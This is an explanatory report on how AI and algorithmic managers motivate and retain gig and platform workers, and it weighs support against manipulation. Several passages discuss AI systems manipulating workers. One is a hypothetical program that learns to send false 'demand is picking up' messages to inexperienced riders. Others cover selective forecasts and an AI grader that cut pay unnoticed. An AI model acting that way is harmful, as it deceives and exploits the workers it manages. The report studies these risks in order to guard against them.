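# AI Managers That Try to Keep People Working: Motivation, Retention and Worker Welfare

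## How software manages, motivates and retains people at work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. An AI manager is a system that does these tasks with machine learning or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), whether or not a human signs off on the result. A rota program that follows fixed rules counts only as algorithmic management, while a system that learns which drivers respond to which bonus is also an AI manager.

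Managers have always had to motivate people and keep them from leaving. Software now does some of this through bonuses, rankings, feedback and well-timed messages. It can help people get better at their work and make a better living from it. It can also keep them by pressuring them, hiding information from them or making it expensive to leave. The two approaches can look similar from the outside because the worker stays in both cases.

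### The tasks, and where software does them

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of software tool. Some tools instruct workers by drawing up schedules, handing out tasks and matching clients to workers. Others monitor workers, tracking things such as their hours, speed, tone on phone calls and signs of fatigue. The rest evaluate workers, including by setting targets, rewarding good work, punishing bad work and keeping a leaderboard. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution with recommendations for EU action, adds recruitment, dismissal and nudging, which means steering people with prompts and messages rather than orders.

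In the United States, 90% of the managers said their firm used at least one of the tools, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the OECD counts software that only collects data on workers, and none of the software has to involve AI. The figures are lower when workers themselves are surveyed. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people across the EU for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* and found that software monitors the working hours of 37% of workers and allocates the working time of 24%. The two surveys do not conflict, because the OECD counts a firm that uses a single tool even if the tool affects few of its staff.

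The European Union's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on work organised through apps and websites, covers systems that "take or support" decisions on assignments, earnings, working time or account closures. The law therefore still applies to a system if a manager clicks "approve" on every recommendation it makes.

In ride-hailing and delivery, an app does nearly all the managing. In warehouses and transport, software tracks where people are and directs their next task. Call centres and sales teams use it to score conversations and run contests, and offices use it to log activity and rate performance. Online freelancers are among the most closely monitored. In *Algorithmic control*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance. Volunteer projects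 use related methods. Since 2026, language models have also run shops with human staff, including one in San Francisco.

### The control loop

Systems that try to keep people working tend to repeat a cycle in which they collect data on a worker, predict what the worker will do, choose an intervention, observe the result and update their predictions. A hypothetical delivery rider illustrates one cycle. At 8:40 on a wet Tuesday evening, she has waited 18 minutes for an order and is about to log off.

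The app already holds most of the data: how long she has waited, how many orders she has had this shift, what she has earned, where she is, and the weather. In *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Xu, Zhang and Miller (2025) used the same kind of data on Toronto drivers, with 498,691 idle records from 2,609 vehicles in early 2020. They merged the records of the city's major ride-hailing companies so that they would not mistake a driver who had switched apps for one who had gone home. A company with only its own records can easily make that mistake.

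Next comes the prediction. Xu and colleagues estimate the hazard of logging off, meaning the risk at each instant that a driver who is still waiting will give up. They write it as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(r)

where h₀(t) is how the risk moves with waiting time for drivers in general, and the score r pushes it up or down for one driver at one moment. The model works out r from the driver's recent waiting periods and from a few numbers that it has learned for that driver alone. Given two waiting periods, it correctly ranked which would end sooner about 72% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. Most waits in Toronto ended within 25 minutes, and drivers who had received no orders that shift left earliest, so 18 empty minutes are a warning sign. EU law limits what else may go into such a prediction. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to process data on a worker's emotional or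 psychological state, so an app may count the rider's idle minutes but may not read frustration from her messages.

The software can now do nothing, send the rider the next nearby order, add money to that order, or tell her that she is three deliveries short of her weekly bonus. It should weigh the cost of each option against how much that option would change her chance of staying, which engineers call uplift. Some options cost very little. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method for volunteer projects that predicts when a person will lose interest and times messages by how close that moment is. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes an experiment in which occasional games and cartoons kept online workers at their tasks for longer and made them faster, with no loss of quality. But a message that urges the rider on and omits that few orders are coming is manipulation,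 which means influence by concealment or by exploiting a weakness.

Suppose she gets €2 extra on an order, accepts it and rides until ten. The system logs the cost, the deliveries and the extra 80 minutes, and its next prediction for riders like her shifts a little. Real systems adjust incentives at very different intervals. *D³-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, developed with the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, that can reset driver bonuses for a whole city every two minutes. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sets incentive budgets for each city once a week.

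The example simplifies what happens in practice. DiDi's controller offers the same bonus to any driver in the same position, regardless of who the driver is, partly because personal rates raise concerns about fairness. Xu and colleagues ran their model only on past records and suggest live monitoring with "flexible interventions" as a later step.

### Why employers want people to stay

Retention can mean that a person works to the end of the evening, comes back next week or stays in the job for years, and employers have different reasons for wanting each. An employer who loses someone for good has to advertise, interview and train a replacement, then wait while the newcomer gets up to speed. A delivery platform often has the more immediate problem of getting enough riders at busy times, because riders choose when to log in and orders bunch at meal times, in bad weather and on holidays. *A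 General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, cites a large platform where several hundred thousand orders a day are cancelled because no rider accepts them.

One remedy is a weekly bonus with tiers, say one reward for 40 deliveries and a larger one for 55. The 40-delivery reward won't motivate a rider who would have reached 40 anyway or one who usually makes 15. Wu and colleagues therefore place each tier just above what riders with a similar history usually complete. They describe the extra effort as small and "freely chosen", and the reward as clear.

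### Output, staying, motivation and welfare

Whether that account is fair depends on what one measures. Output is what a person gets done, such as deliveries, calls or sales. Staying is whether they keep working, over an evening, a week or a career. Motivation is why they do so. People may work because they enjoy or value the work, or because of a reward, a threat or guilt. This distinction is central to self-determination theory, which explains good motivation by people's psychological needs. Welfare is how well their life goes, including pay, hours, health, stress and satisfaction. Companies routinely record output and staying. They have to ask people about their motivation and welfare, and to assess welfare they also have to compare pay with hours and look at health.

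A bonus can increase a worker's output and hours while leaving her worse off. Suppose a rider usually completes 40 deliveries in a 20-hour week at €5 each, or €10 an hour. The app offers her €30 if she reaches 50 by Sunday night. By Friday she has her usual 40 and decides to try, but orders are scarce, and after nine more hours over two late evenings she is at 49 when the week closes. The platform has gained nine deliveries and pays no bonus. She has earned €45 for the nine hours, half her usual rate, and has lost two nights' sleep. She would have refused those terms if anyone had stated them beforehand, but she kept going because she was getting closer to 50. Her output rose by 22.5% and her hours by 45%, so the bonus offer would look successful on a dashboard that showed only those two figures.

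### Why the target matters

Engineers give a system of this kind a quantity to make as large as possible. At DiDi it is completed rides or the value of transactions. Put simply, and leaving out a small tolerance and a ceiling on each bonus, the problem is to

maximise Σ r·p(b), subject to Σ b·p(b) ≤ C·Σ r·p(b)

where r is the platform's revenue from an order, b is the bonus on offer, p(b) is the chance that a driver completes the order at that bonus, and C is the share of revenue that the company is willing to spend. The bonus does two things in this formula: it makes completion more likely, and it uses up the budget. Nothing in the formula counts it as income for a driver.

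Drivers do not necessarily lose from this, since the bonuses add to their income. In a live test, Chen and colleagues at DiDi raised completed rides by 1.59% under the same budget limits. But if drivers' hourly earnings had fallen, the formula would not have counted the loss. Other systems have the same gap. At Uber, the planners maximise value to the business. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) describes a method for deciding where to raise drivers' bonuses to maximise the platform's operating profit, and it lists drivers' earnings among the topics for future research.

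Weng and Yu (2021), in *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, observe that dispatch rules mostly aim to satisfy customers or use fewer riders. They designed one that instead minimises riders' waiting time without letting the customer's experience fall below a minimum standard.

The choice of target matters more as systems learn from results. A system scored on hours online gets the same credit for an hour a rider was glad to work as for an hour she spent chasing a bonus she would miss. If misleading messages produce more hours than honest ones, the system will learn to send them, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

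### What trials, correlations and case reports can establish

The cleanest way to learn how a management practice affects people is to assign it at random. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, did this with about 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs. Everyone had the same task, labelling medical images. The researchers told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical research, gave a second group no purpose, and told a third that their work would be discarded. People were more likely to take part when the task had a meaningful purpose, and because the groups were assigned at random, the framing caused the difference. That finding holds for the people, task and outcome in the trial. It does not show whether a meaningful purpose would keep people in a job for a year, or how it would affect their welfare.

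The setting of a study also affects the size of the result. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of generative AI as a tool for workers rather than as their manager. Productivity rose by about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and by 15 to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. Until someone repeats the laboratory studies of AI managers in workplaces, it is reasonable to expect similarly smaller effects there.

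A further problem on platforms is that drivers compete for the same passengers. A bonus given to half the drivers may increase their rides partly by taking rides from the other half, so some of the gain would vanish if every driver got it. Chen and colleagues at Uber warn for this kind of reason that trials on individuals may not predict what happens to a whole market. Trials are also slow. Wu and colleagues calculate that a proper test of nine bonus offers on five groups of riders, with 512 riders per group each week, would take 18 weeks, which is longer than the campaign it should inform. They propose combining a short trial with past records, but their evidence that this can estimate riders' responses comes from simulations.

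A correlation does not show that one thing causes another. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more stress and less autonomy among workers whose location is tracked and whose tasks are directed by software. The software may be the cause, but these jobs are concentrated in sectors such as transport, logistics and mining, where the work may be stressful anyway, and a survey taken at one time cannot fully separate the effects of the software from those of the job. Company records are much larger but have the same weakness. Uber has larger incentive budgets in larger cities, which would have more rides anyway, so a careless comparison would overstate the effect of bonuses. The Toronto model can predict who is likely to log off but not what would make them stay, and Xu and colleagues point to randomised or similar designs to find that out. Correlational studies can, however, cover whole countries,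 many years and practices that no company would allow researchers to test in a trial.

Case reports include court judgments, journalists' investigations and engineers' accounts of their own systems. A good one establishes that something happened and often how. For example, the Uber paper documents that the company uses software to allocate its incentive budgets every week and explains the method, which no survey of drivers could have uncovered. One proven instance of a platform hiding pay information from its workers refutes the claim that platforms never do so. Researchers need a survey to learn how common the practice is, and a trial or something close to one to learn how much it affects workers' earnings or retention.

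## Psychological needs, and how support differs from manipulation

Trials and company records can show that a message kept a rider working for another hour. Judging whether the message helped her also requires a theory of what people need from work and an account of what makes some kinds of influence wrong. Self-determination theory covers needs, and the accounts of influence come mostly from philosophers who study manipulation.

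### Three needs and six kinds of motivation

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory on experiments that Deci began around 1970. They argue that people do well when they can satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being effective) and relatedness (being connected to other people). People can act autonomously while working with others or following instructions. For example, a rider acts autonomously when she follows a suggested route because she can see that it is quicker.

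In *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,192 articles that apply the theory to work. They explain that psychologists call the theory's psychological needs basic because people in different cultures have them, because satisfying them contributes to well-being, and because one cannot replace another. If that is right, a company cannot make up for a worker's isolation by sending her more feedback.

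The theory also sorts motivation by how fully a person accepts the reason for working as her own. Six riders offered the same evening order might each see it differently. The first sees no point in taking it (amotivation), the second wants the fee (external regulation), and the third would feel guilty about declining (introjected regulation). The fourth thinks it matters that people who cannot cook get a hot meal (identified regulation), the fifth regards looking after others as part of who she is (integrated regulation), and the sixth simply likes cycling through the city at night (intrinsic motivation). The theory classes the second and third riders' motivation as controlled and that of the last three as autonomous.

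Self-determination theory distinguishes between kinds of motivation, whereas many older theories treat motivation as a single quantity, so that a bonus adds to existing enjoyment. The pooled studies that Gagné and colleagues summarise give some support to this distinction. Workers motivated mainly by rewards or avoiding punishment perform about as well as anyone else but have worse well-being. Belief in the importance of the work is the best predictor of performance, and enjoyment is the best predictor of nearly everything else. Motivation by guilt or ego is associated with better performance but worse well-being, which is a reason to worry about apps that make riders feel bad about logging off.

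These are mostly correlations across people, and they may not hold for one person from hour to hour. Gagné and colleagues describe a study in which human resources staff filled in surveys five times a day. People with more autonomous motivation were more productive than their colleagues, but a given person was no more productive on days when their motivation was more autonomous. Most of the evidence for the theory concerns whole jobs, so it may not apply to software that adjusts its messages by the minute.

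### Informing and controlling

Deci and Ryan argued that a reward or a piece of feedback can support a person's competence by showing her that she is good at something, or undermine her autonomy by pressing her to behave in a certain way. A platform could support a rider's competence by paying her €10 with a note that all 30 of her deliveries that week arrived hot, and explaining which of her habits made the difference. It could undermine her autonomy by announcing on Monday that she will lose €10 if a single delivery is late, and showing her a countdown.

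Wording alone can affect whether a message works. Gagné and colleagues cite an experiment with brochures meant to reduce prejudice. Readers of a brochure that supported their autonomy showed less prejudice than a comparison group, and readers of one in controlling language showed more. The experiment was not about work, but it shows that a controlling message can have the opposite of its intended effect.

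### The dispute over rewards

Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about whether rewards reduce people's enjoyment of a task. In a typical experiment, the researcher gives people an interesting puzzle and promises to pay half of them. Later the payment stops, and the researcher leaves each person alone with the puzzle and alternatives such as magazines. The time people then spend on the puzzle is the free-choice measure of intrinsic motivation. Many researchers also ask people how interesting they found the puzzle.

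Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about 100 such studies in 1994 and found little cause for concern. They defended the result in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), arguing that rewards do harm only under a narrow set of conditions that are easy to avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* and reached the opposite conclusion. Lehtivuori (2023) applied their method to 142 experiments in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* The table gives both sets of results as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A minus sign means the reward reduced motivation.

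| What people received | Free choice, Deci and colleagues | Free choice, Lehtivuori | Reported interest, Deci and colleagues | Reported interest, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | not significant |
| Reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | not significant | +0.11 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

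If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people persisted longer than the average rewarded person. But in Lehtivuori's analysis, surprise rewards had no significant effect on free choice, and neither did rewards that people received whether or not they did the task.

The critics replied the same year. In *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation*, Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron (1999) argued that a reward's effect depends on the standard a person has to meet. In their analysis, rewards for meeting a vague standard reduced free choice, while rewards for meeting a definite standard left it unchanged and increased reported interest. Rewards for beating other people increased both free choice and reported interest. They proposed that paying someone for minimal or ill-defined work signals that the task is trivial, while paying for a specific, high standard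 signals that it matters. They also reported that rewards increase people's sense of self-determination, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that expects rewards to feel controlling.

Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, answered that the critics had confused feeling in control of a result with feeling self-determined in the theory's sense. A rider may know that her bonus depends on her own deliveries and still feel that the bonus, not her own wish, keeps her out at night. They also objected to the critics' analysis of rewards for performance. They accepted as reliable one new finding, from six studies, that people who expect others to judge them by a high standard are less intrinsically motivated without a reward than with one.

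Lehtivuori's figures settle part of this. People do tend to drop a task sooner once the reward stops, even if the reward was for doing well. But rewards for doing well slightly increased people's reported interest, which is closer to what the critics found. How long people continue a task and how much interest they report may measure different things.

The findings from workplaces are weaker and less consistent. Lehtivuori also pooled 42 groups of workers and found almost no correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), with very large differences between studies. Where workers felt that the pay controlled them more than it informed them, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Base salary and positive feedback each had a positive correlation of 0.19. These correlations don't show cause and effect, and workplace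 studies usually ask about motivation while the pay continues, whereas the experiments measure it after the reward has ended.

Researchers still disagree about whether financial incentives undermine motivation, and Saini, Uppal and Howard (2025), in *Perceived financial incentive salience and its undermining effect*, note that both sides can now cite meta-analyses. They studied how strongly an incentive stands out to workers and whether it changes their motivation by frustrating their autonomy. Gagné and colleagues add that most of the pooled experiments used simple, repetitive tasks, so the results may not carry over to complex work.

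AI managers can still offer bonuses. Many people deliver meals for the money, and a bonus cannot spoil enjoyment they never had. The puzzle experiments are a better guide to volunteer projects, where someone might label photographs of galaxies for pleasure, get paid for a month and then stop getting paid, much like the participants. Pay can also support psychological needs. Gagné and colleagues cite evidence that financial insecurity damages health partly by leaving those needs unmet. They also report that fair pay feels less controlling, which counts against bonus rules that workers cannot understand or compare.

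### What to expect when software does the managing

*How algorithmic management influences worker motivation* (Gagné, Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to management by software. Its predictions differ between management tasks, and most depend on details that a designer can change.

When software assigns work, autonomy is most at risk. A driver who has to accept a trip before seeing the destination, and who loses standing if she declines, has little real choice. Fixed routes and time limits also keep her from using what she knows about the city. This reduces her competence, because people lose skills they stop practising, as pilots can when the autopilot does most of the flying. Relatedness can suffer too. If a home-care system allots a standard time to each task and fills the minutes saved with extra patients, the nurse has less time to talk to each of them. Software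 that lets people choose between tasks, or swap shifts with colleagues, should have the opposite effects.

Monitoring tends to feel controlling, and it leads people to focus on whatever the system measures. A call-centre agent who knows that software times her calls may end one before she has solved the customer's problem. The theory predicts less damage if the employer uses the data to help workers improve and lets them help decide what to record.

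The theory makes conflicting predictions about ratings and feedback. Software can give feedback more often and more precisely than a busy supervisor, which should help people feel competent. But much of this feedback is a score or a position in a ranking, which shows a worker that she is behind without showing her what to do differently. If the company keeps changing the formula, what she has learned about it soon goes out of date. Rankings should also weaken relatedness, since they turn colleagues into rivals. Here the theory is at odds with Eisenberger and colleagues' finding that rewards for beating other people increase interest, and trials of workplace contests can help resolve the disagreement.

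Tying pay closely to these scores should reduce autonomy further, for the reasons Deci and Ryan gave about rewards in general. But a clear bonus for a skill the worker is trying to learn could serve more as feedback than as control.

Replacing the supervisor altogether removes a person who might have noticed that a worker was struggling. Workers often make up for this by setting up online groups, where they swap advice about what the algorithm rewards. These groups give them companionship and some of the understanding of the system that the company has withheld.

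Most of these predictions are negative, and some of the researchers think the field focuses too much on bad outcomes. Parent-Rocheleau, Gagné and Bujold (2024), in *A self-determination theory framework to develop motivation-enhancing algorithmic management*, call this focus "somewhat fatalistic" and set out features that would support the needs instead. A survey of more than 600 gig workers gives their view some support. Gagne (2023) found that algorithmic management did not "in and of itself" influence the workers' motivation.

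### What makes influence manipulative

A tactic can satisfy a need and still be manipulative, so the theory of needs cannot by itself distinguish support from manipulation. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion differs because the other person can see it and answer back. Coercion is also visible, but it takes away the acceptable alternatives. On their account, hiding the influence causes the harm, because people cannot consent to or resist an influence they do not know about.

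In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues compared this definition with several others and identified four features that a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Engineers can look for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For a system scored on riders' hours, part of it might run

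message → what the rider believes → hours online → reward

The system has an incentive to change what the rider believes, because doing so can raise its reward. An honest forecast also works by changing beliefs, so the incentive alone does not make a message manipulative. Some systems also don't act on their incentives, since they may have too little data or too little power over people to find a way. Carroll and colleagues add that systems that plan over longer periods have more opportunities, because a long run of recommendations might get someone addicted even though a single one cannot. They also describe how a video service scored on engagement could draw viewers into a long series, so that they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. Similarly, the rider who had nearly reached 50 deliveries stayed out late because of the work she had already done.

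Intent distinguishes a pattern of behaviour from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They take no position on whether the system has a mind, and they hold that its designers remain responsible for what it does.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because workers may misunderstand the software, and asking whether an app influenced them encourages them to say yes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that more covertness will usually mean more manipulation but warn against treating the two as nearly the same. For example, a casino's customers can know exactly why the machines flash and still find it hard to leave.

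Manipulation is hard to define by the harm it does, because some influence that bypasses people's reasoning does them good. Governments that change the default on organ donor forms get many more donors, largely because people do not bother to tick another box. Harm is also difficult to judge over any length of time, because it depends on how someone would have fared without the influence, and people's habits and wishes change anyway.

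### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Suppose a delivery platform has a program that chooses one of three messages to send whenever a rider is about to log off, and learns which one keeps riders online longest. One of the messages is "Demand is picking up near you", and the program may send it whether or not it is true. After some weeks, though nobody at the company planned it, the program sends that message to new riders on quiet nights because they have not yet learned to ignore it.

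Carroll and colleagues report a test for intent that their co-author Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The program could have sent another message, it records the hours, it estimates how many extra hours each message produces, and extra hours are its reward. It therefore intends the extra hours in this thin sense. It does not intend to deceive anyone, because it does not represent what riders believe or whether the message is true.

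The program is therefore probably not a manipulator under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, which requires the hidden influence itself to be intentional. Marcia Baron's looser account requires only that a manipulator intend the goal and be reckless about how to reach it. That fits the company rather well, and it fits better once someone there has looked at the results and left the program running. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a similar approach. One can attribute an intention to an AI system based on what its designers wanted or what the product is for, or set intention aside and ask what harm the designers could have foreseen, as courts do in negligence cases.

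Whichever account is right, the rider stays because of something false that she cannot check, and because she is new. If manipulation means influence that works by concealment or by exploiting a weakness, then the program manipulates her, and intent matters mainly for deciding whom to blame.

Asking about intent does have a practical use, because it means asking whether the program would change its behaviour if its messages had different effects. If the false message began to send riders home, a program using a fixed template would keep sending it, while one that learns would soon stop. An auditor who found that the program sent false messages only where they kept riders working longer could rule out a simple error.

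### Four working questions

Neither literature offers a test that a manager, regulator or worker could apply to a particular bonus or message. The following four questions are this report's own synthesis of ideas from both, and nobody has validated them as a scale.

1. Would the tactic still work if the worker knew how and why the company was using it?
2. Does the worker gain skill, income or information that she keeps after leaving?
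3. Do resting and leaving stay as easy as before?
4. Does the tactic serve a goal that the worker endorses on reflection?

One test for manipulation is whether a tactic would still work if the worker knew about it. This catches tactics that depend on hiding something, but it misses open pressure, such as guilt, and can wrongly flag harmless surprises, so it should not be the only test. For tactics meant to support a worker's competence, another test is what she keeps when she leaves. A course in handling difficult customers passes easily because she keeps the skills, while a gold badge that disappears with her account fails.

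Every good job is hard to leave, so that alone is not a sign of manipulation. If a platform raises its pay, a rider gives up more by quitting, but only because staying has become better. The worry is about losses that the company imposes on workers who rest or leave, such as a rank that falls after a weekend off, or a record of good ratings that a rider cannot take to another platform.

Endorsement on reflection comes from the theory's distinction between adopting a goal as one's own and merely giving in to it. A tired worker who taps "continue" has shown little endorsement of working longer. It is better to ask her on a day off, when she can see last month's hours and earnings. Even then, her answer may partly reflect what using the app has led her to want.

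### Two messages to a tired driver

A driver has driven for nine hours and earned €144 after fuel, or €16 an hour. At half past ten, she is about to log off. Here are two messages the app might send.

- "On recent Tuesdays, drivers near you earned about €9 an hour between now and midnight."
- "You're only €6 away from €150! Keep going?"

The forecast works only because she understands it. She can compare €9 with the €16 she has been making and decide that the extra hour is not worth it. The other message works best if she does not think about it. At €9 an hour she would need 40 minutes to earn the €6, and nothing happens at €150, which the software picked because it was the next round number. If the app told her that, the message would lose most of its pull, though perhaps not all, since people like round numbers.

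She would keep the extra €6 in either case. She also learns something about late Tuesdays from the forecast that she can use next week, or on another app. Neither message penalizes logging off, but the forecast gives her a reason to consider stopping, while the reminder makes stopping feel like a small failure just when she is least able to question that feeling. If she had set the €150 target herself, to cover the rent, the reminder would serve her own goal and be much less objectionable, though she might still want to know that the last €6 would take 40 minutes.

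True information can also mislead. On a busy night the forecast might be €25 an hour, and the driver might well stay. A system scored on hours worked would learn to send forecasts on busy nights and withhold them on slow ones. Every message would be accurate, but drivers would still come to overestimate what late work pays. So it matters whether the app also sends the forecast when it is bad. Even an accurate forecast does nothing to reduce the danger of driving after nine hours, and a compulsory break would reduce that danger more than any message.

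### When a tactic meets a real need

Belonging is a harder case. Suppose a platform puts riders into groups of eight, as DiDi has put drivers into teams, and gives each group a chat and a weekly target. The riders are lonely at work, and some become friends. They warn each other about icy roads and dangerous junctions. The software then learns that a rider who is about to log off will usually keep working if she gets a message that her group is four deliveries short. One rider now works six more hours a week and tells a researcher that she likes the job more than she used to.

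The group does satisfy her need for relatedness, and she would score higher on a survey of needs. There may be nothing hidden about it either, since she knows the app is designed to increase deliveries. People have always worked longer for colleagues they care about, and it would be insulting to tell her that her friendships are fake just because a company arranged them.

But her reasons for staying out late may have changed. Some nights she stays because she enjoys the company, and other nights because she would feel guilty about letting seven people down, which the theory counts as controlled motivation. Even good reasons carry a risk, because people who value their work may find it harder to switch off from it. Gagné and colleagues report mixed evidence on this. One study linked autonomous motivation to more mental distance from work in free time, another found no link, and a third found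 that it predicted less distance later. Gagné and colleagues also describe people who find an activity meaningful although it conflicts with their deeper values. An example would be someone who is proud of never failing her group but also thinks she should be at home with her children.

The four questions show that the platform has made her place among her friends depend on her hours, so she now risks losing that place when she rests. If she leaves the job, she loses the chat as well. The company could undo this without breaking up the group by keeping the chat open to people who are resting or have quit, dropping the shared target, and no longer mentioning the group when someone tries to log off. If she still chose to work the extra six hours, that would be good evidence that she wanted them. If her hours fell back while the friendships carried on, that would mean the company had been using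 her friendships to keep her at work.

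## Laboratory and online experiments comparing AI and human managers

Self-determination theory predicts that ratings from software will often feel controlling. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning them a human or an AI manager. Most experiments so far took participants less than an hour. Their results conflict on whether AI managers do harm, partly because they compare different things. In some, software rates the work by its own standards, while in others everyone gets the same kind of feedback and only the named source changes.

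### A factory in Minecraft

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools. They recruited 382 workers who already played the game and so had some idea of their own skill. Each worker first rated that skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. They then had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several stages and can be done in different ways. A manager watched and graded them after every round on the same three levels. A beginner grade paid nothing, an intermediate grade 20 cents and an advanced grade 50 cents, on top of a fixed fee of $7.80.

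Each worker was randomly assigned one of four kinds of manager. The first two were human, chosen because they had finished the training session fastest. One kind graded alone, and the other saw an AI's recommendation first, though their workers knew only that the manager was a human player. The third was a rule-based AI, which also supplied those recommendations. It graded workers by how quickly they moved through the stages, following principles set by people. The fourth was a decision-tree AI, which reached a grade through a series of branching questions and had learned from the grades that online workers gave to recordings of play.

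| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round | Fairness | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ | baseline | baseline |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ | −0.31 (−0.63 to 0.01) | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.08) |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ | 0.00 (−0.33 to 0.33) | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.05) |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ | −0.41 (−0.70 to −0.11) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

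The last two columns show how workers' answers differed from those of workers with a human manager. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less in bonuses, but on average they considered their grades just as fair and did not report clearly lower motivation. Dong and colleagues warn that AI managers could become instruments of "silent exploitation".

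### Where the lower pay came from

The rule-based AI was not harsh across the board. It gave the worthless beginner grade about half as often as human managers did. But it almost never gave the top grade, and human managers gave that 46% of the time. Average pay follows from these shares:

human: 0.32 × 20¢ + 0.46 × 50¢ ≈ 29¢

rule-based AI: 0.88 × 20¢ + 0.01 × 50¢ ≈ 18¢

If the human managers had marked every advanced worker as intermediate, they would have paid under 16 cents, less than the AI did. The missing top grade therefore accounts for the whole gap, and the AI's leniency at the bottom of the scale narrowed it slightly.

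It is harder to say whether the workers were underpaid, because nobody had an independent measure of what they deserved. If managers had accepted workers' own opinions of their skill, average pay would have been about 28 cents, close to what the human managers gave. But people may overrate themselves, and the human managers had no reason to be strict, since they did not fund the bonuses and earned 50 cents a round whatever grades they gave. However, Dong and colleagues had fitted the rule-based AI to the spread of human grades, so they presumably did not intend to make the top grade almost impossible to get. A company could also cut its workers' pay unintentionally in this way.

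### Why the workers did not object

Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness closely followed their grades. Compared with workers who got a lower grade than they had given themselves, those who got the same grade rated fairness 0.72 higher, and those who got a higher grade rated it 1.30 higher. Under the rule-based AI, these differences shrank to about 0.31 and 0.61, and a disappointing grade felt less unfair than it did from a human manager.

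Dong and colleagues suggest that people can take a low grade from a person as disrespect, but do not think a program means anything by it. This explanation fits the finding that workers whose human managers had AI advice reacted to their grades much as other human-managed workers did. It also fits an experiment by Brice Corgnet, summarised in Strobel's *The impact of process automation on performance* (2025), in which workers reacted less badly when an algorithm dismissed someone than when a person did.

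Some of the apparent tolerance of AI may also simply reflect that people mind a smaller bonus less than no bonus. About 31% of workers considered themselves advanced and the rule-based AI agreed about 1% of the time, so workers disappointed by its grade typically got 20 cents instead of 50. Human managers gave beginner grades 23% of the time, although only 8% of workers called themselves beginners, so many of their disappointed workers got nothing. The analysis counts both cases as a grade below the worker's self-rating.

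### Was motivation really unharmed?

After each round, and before seeing their grade, workers answered four questions about their enjoyment, effort, sense of pressure and sense of choice. The confidence interval for the rule-based AI's effect on motivation runs from −0.20 to 0.05. It includes −0.14, the estimated effect of the decision-tree AI, which Dong and colleagues treat as a real loss of motivation. The rule-based AI may therefore have reduced motivation just as much. The experiment did not detect harm from the rule-based AI, but this is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests.

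The stakes were also low. Over three rounds, the average worker earned about 33 cents less under the rule-based AI, a drop of roughly 4% in total pay, from about $8.67 to $8.34 including the fixed fee. A rider whose whole income depends on her ratings would notice a 40% cut much more.

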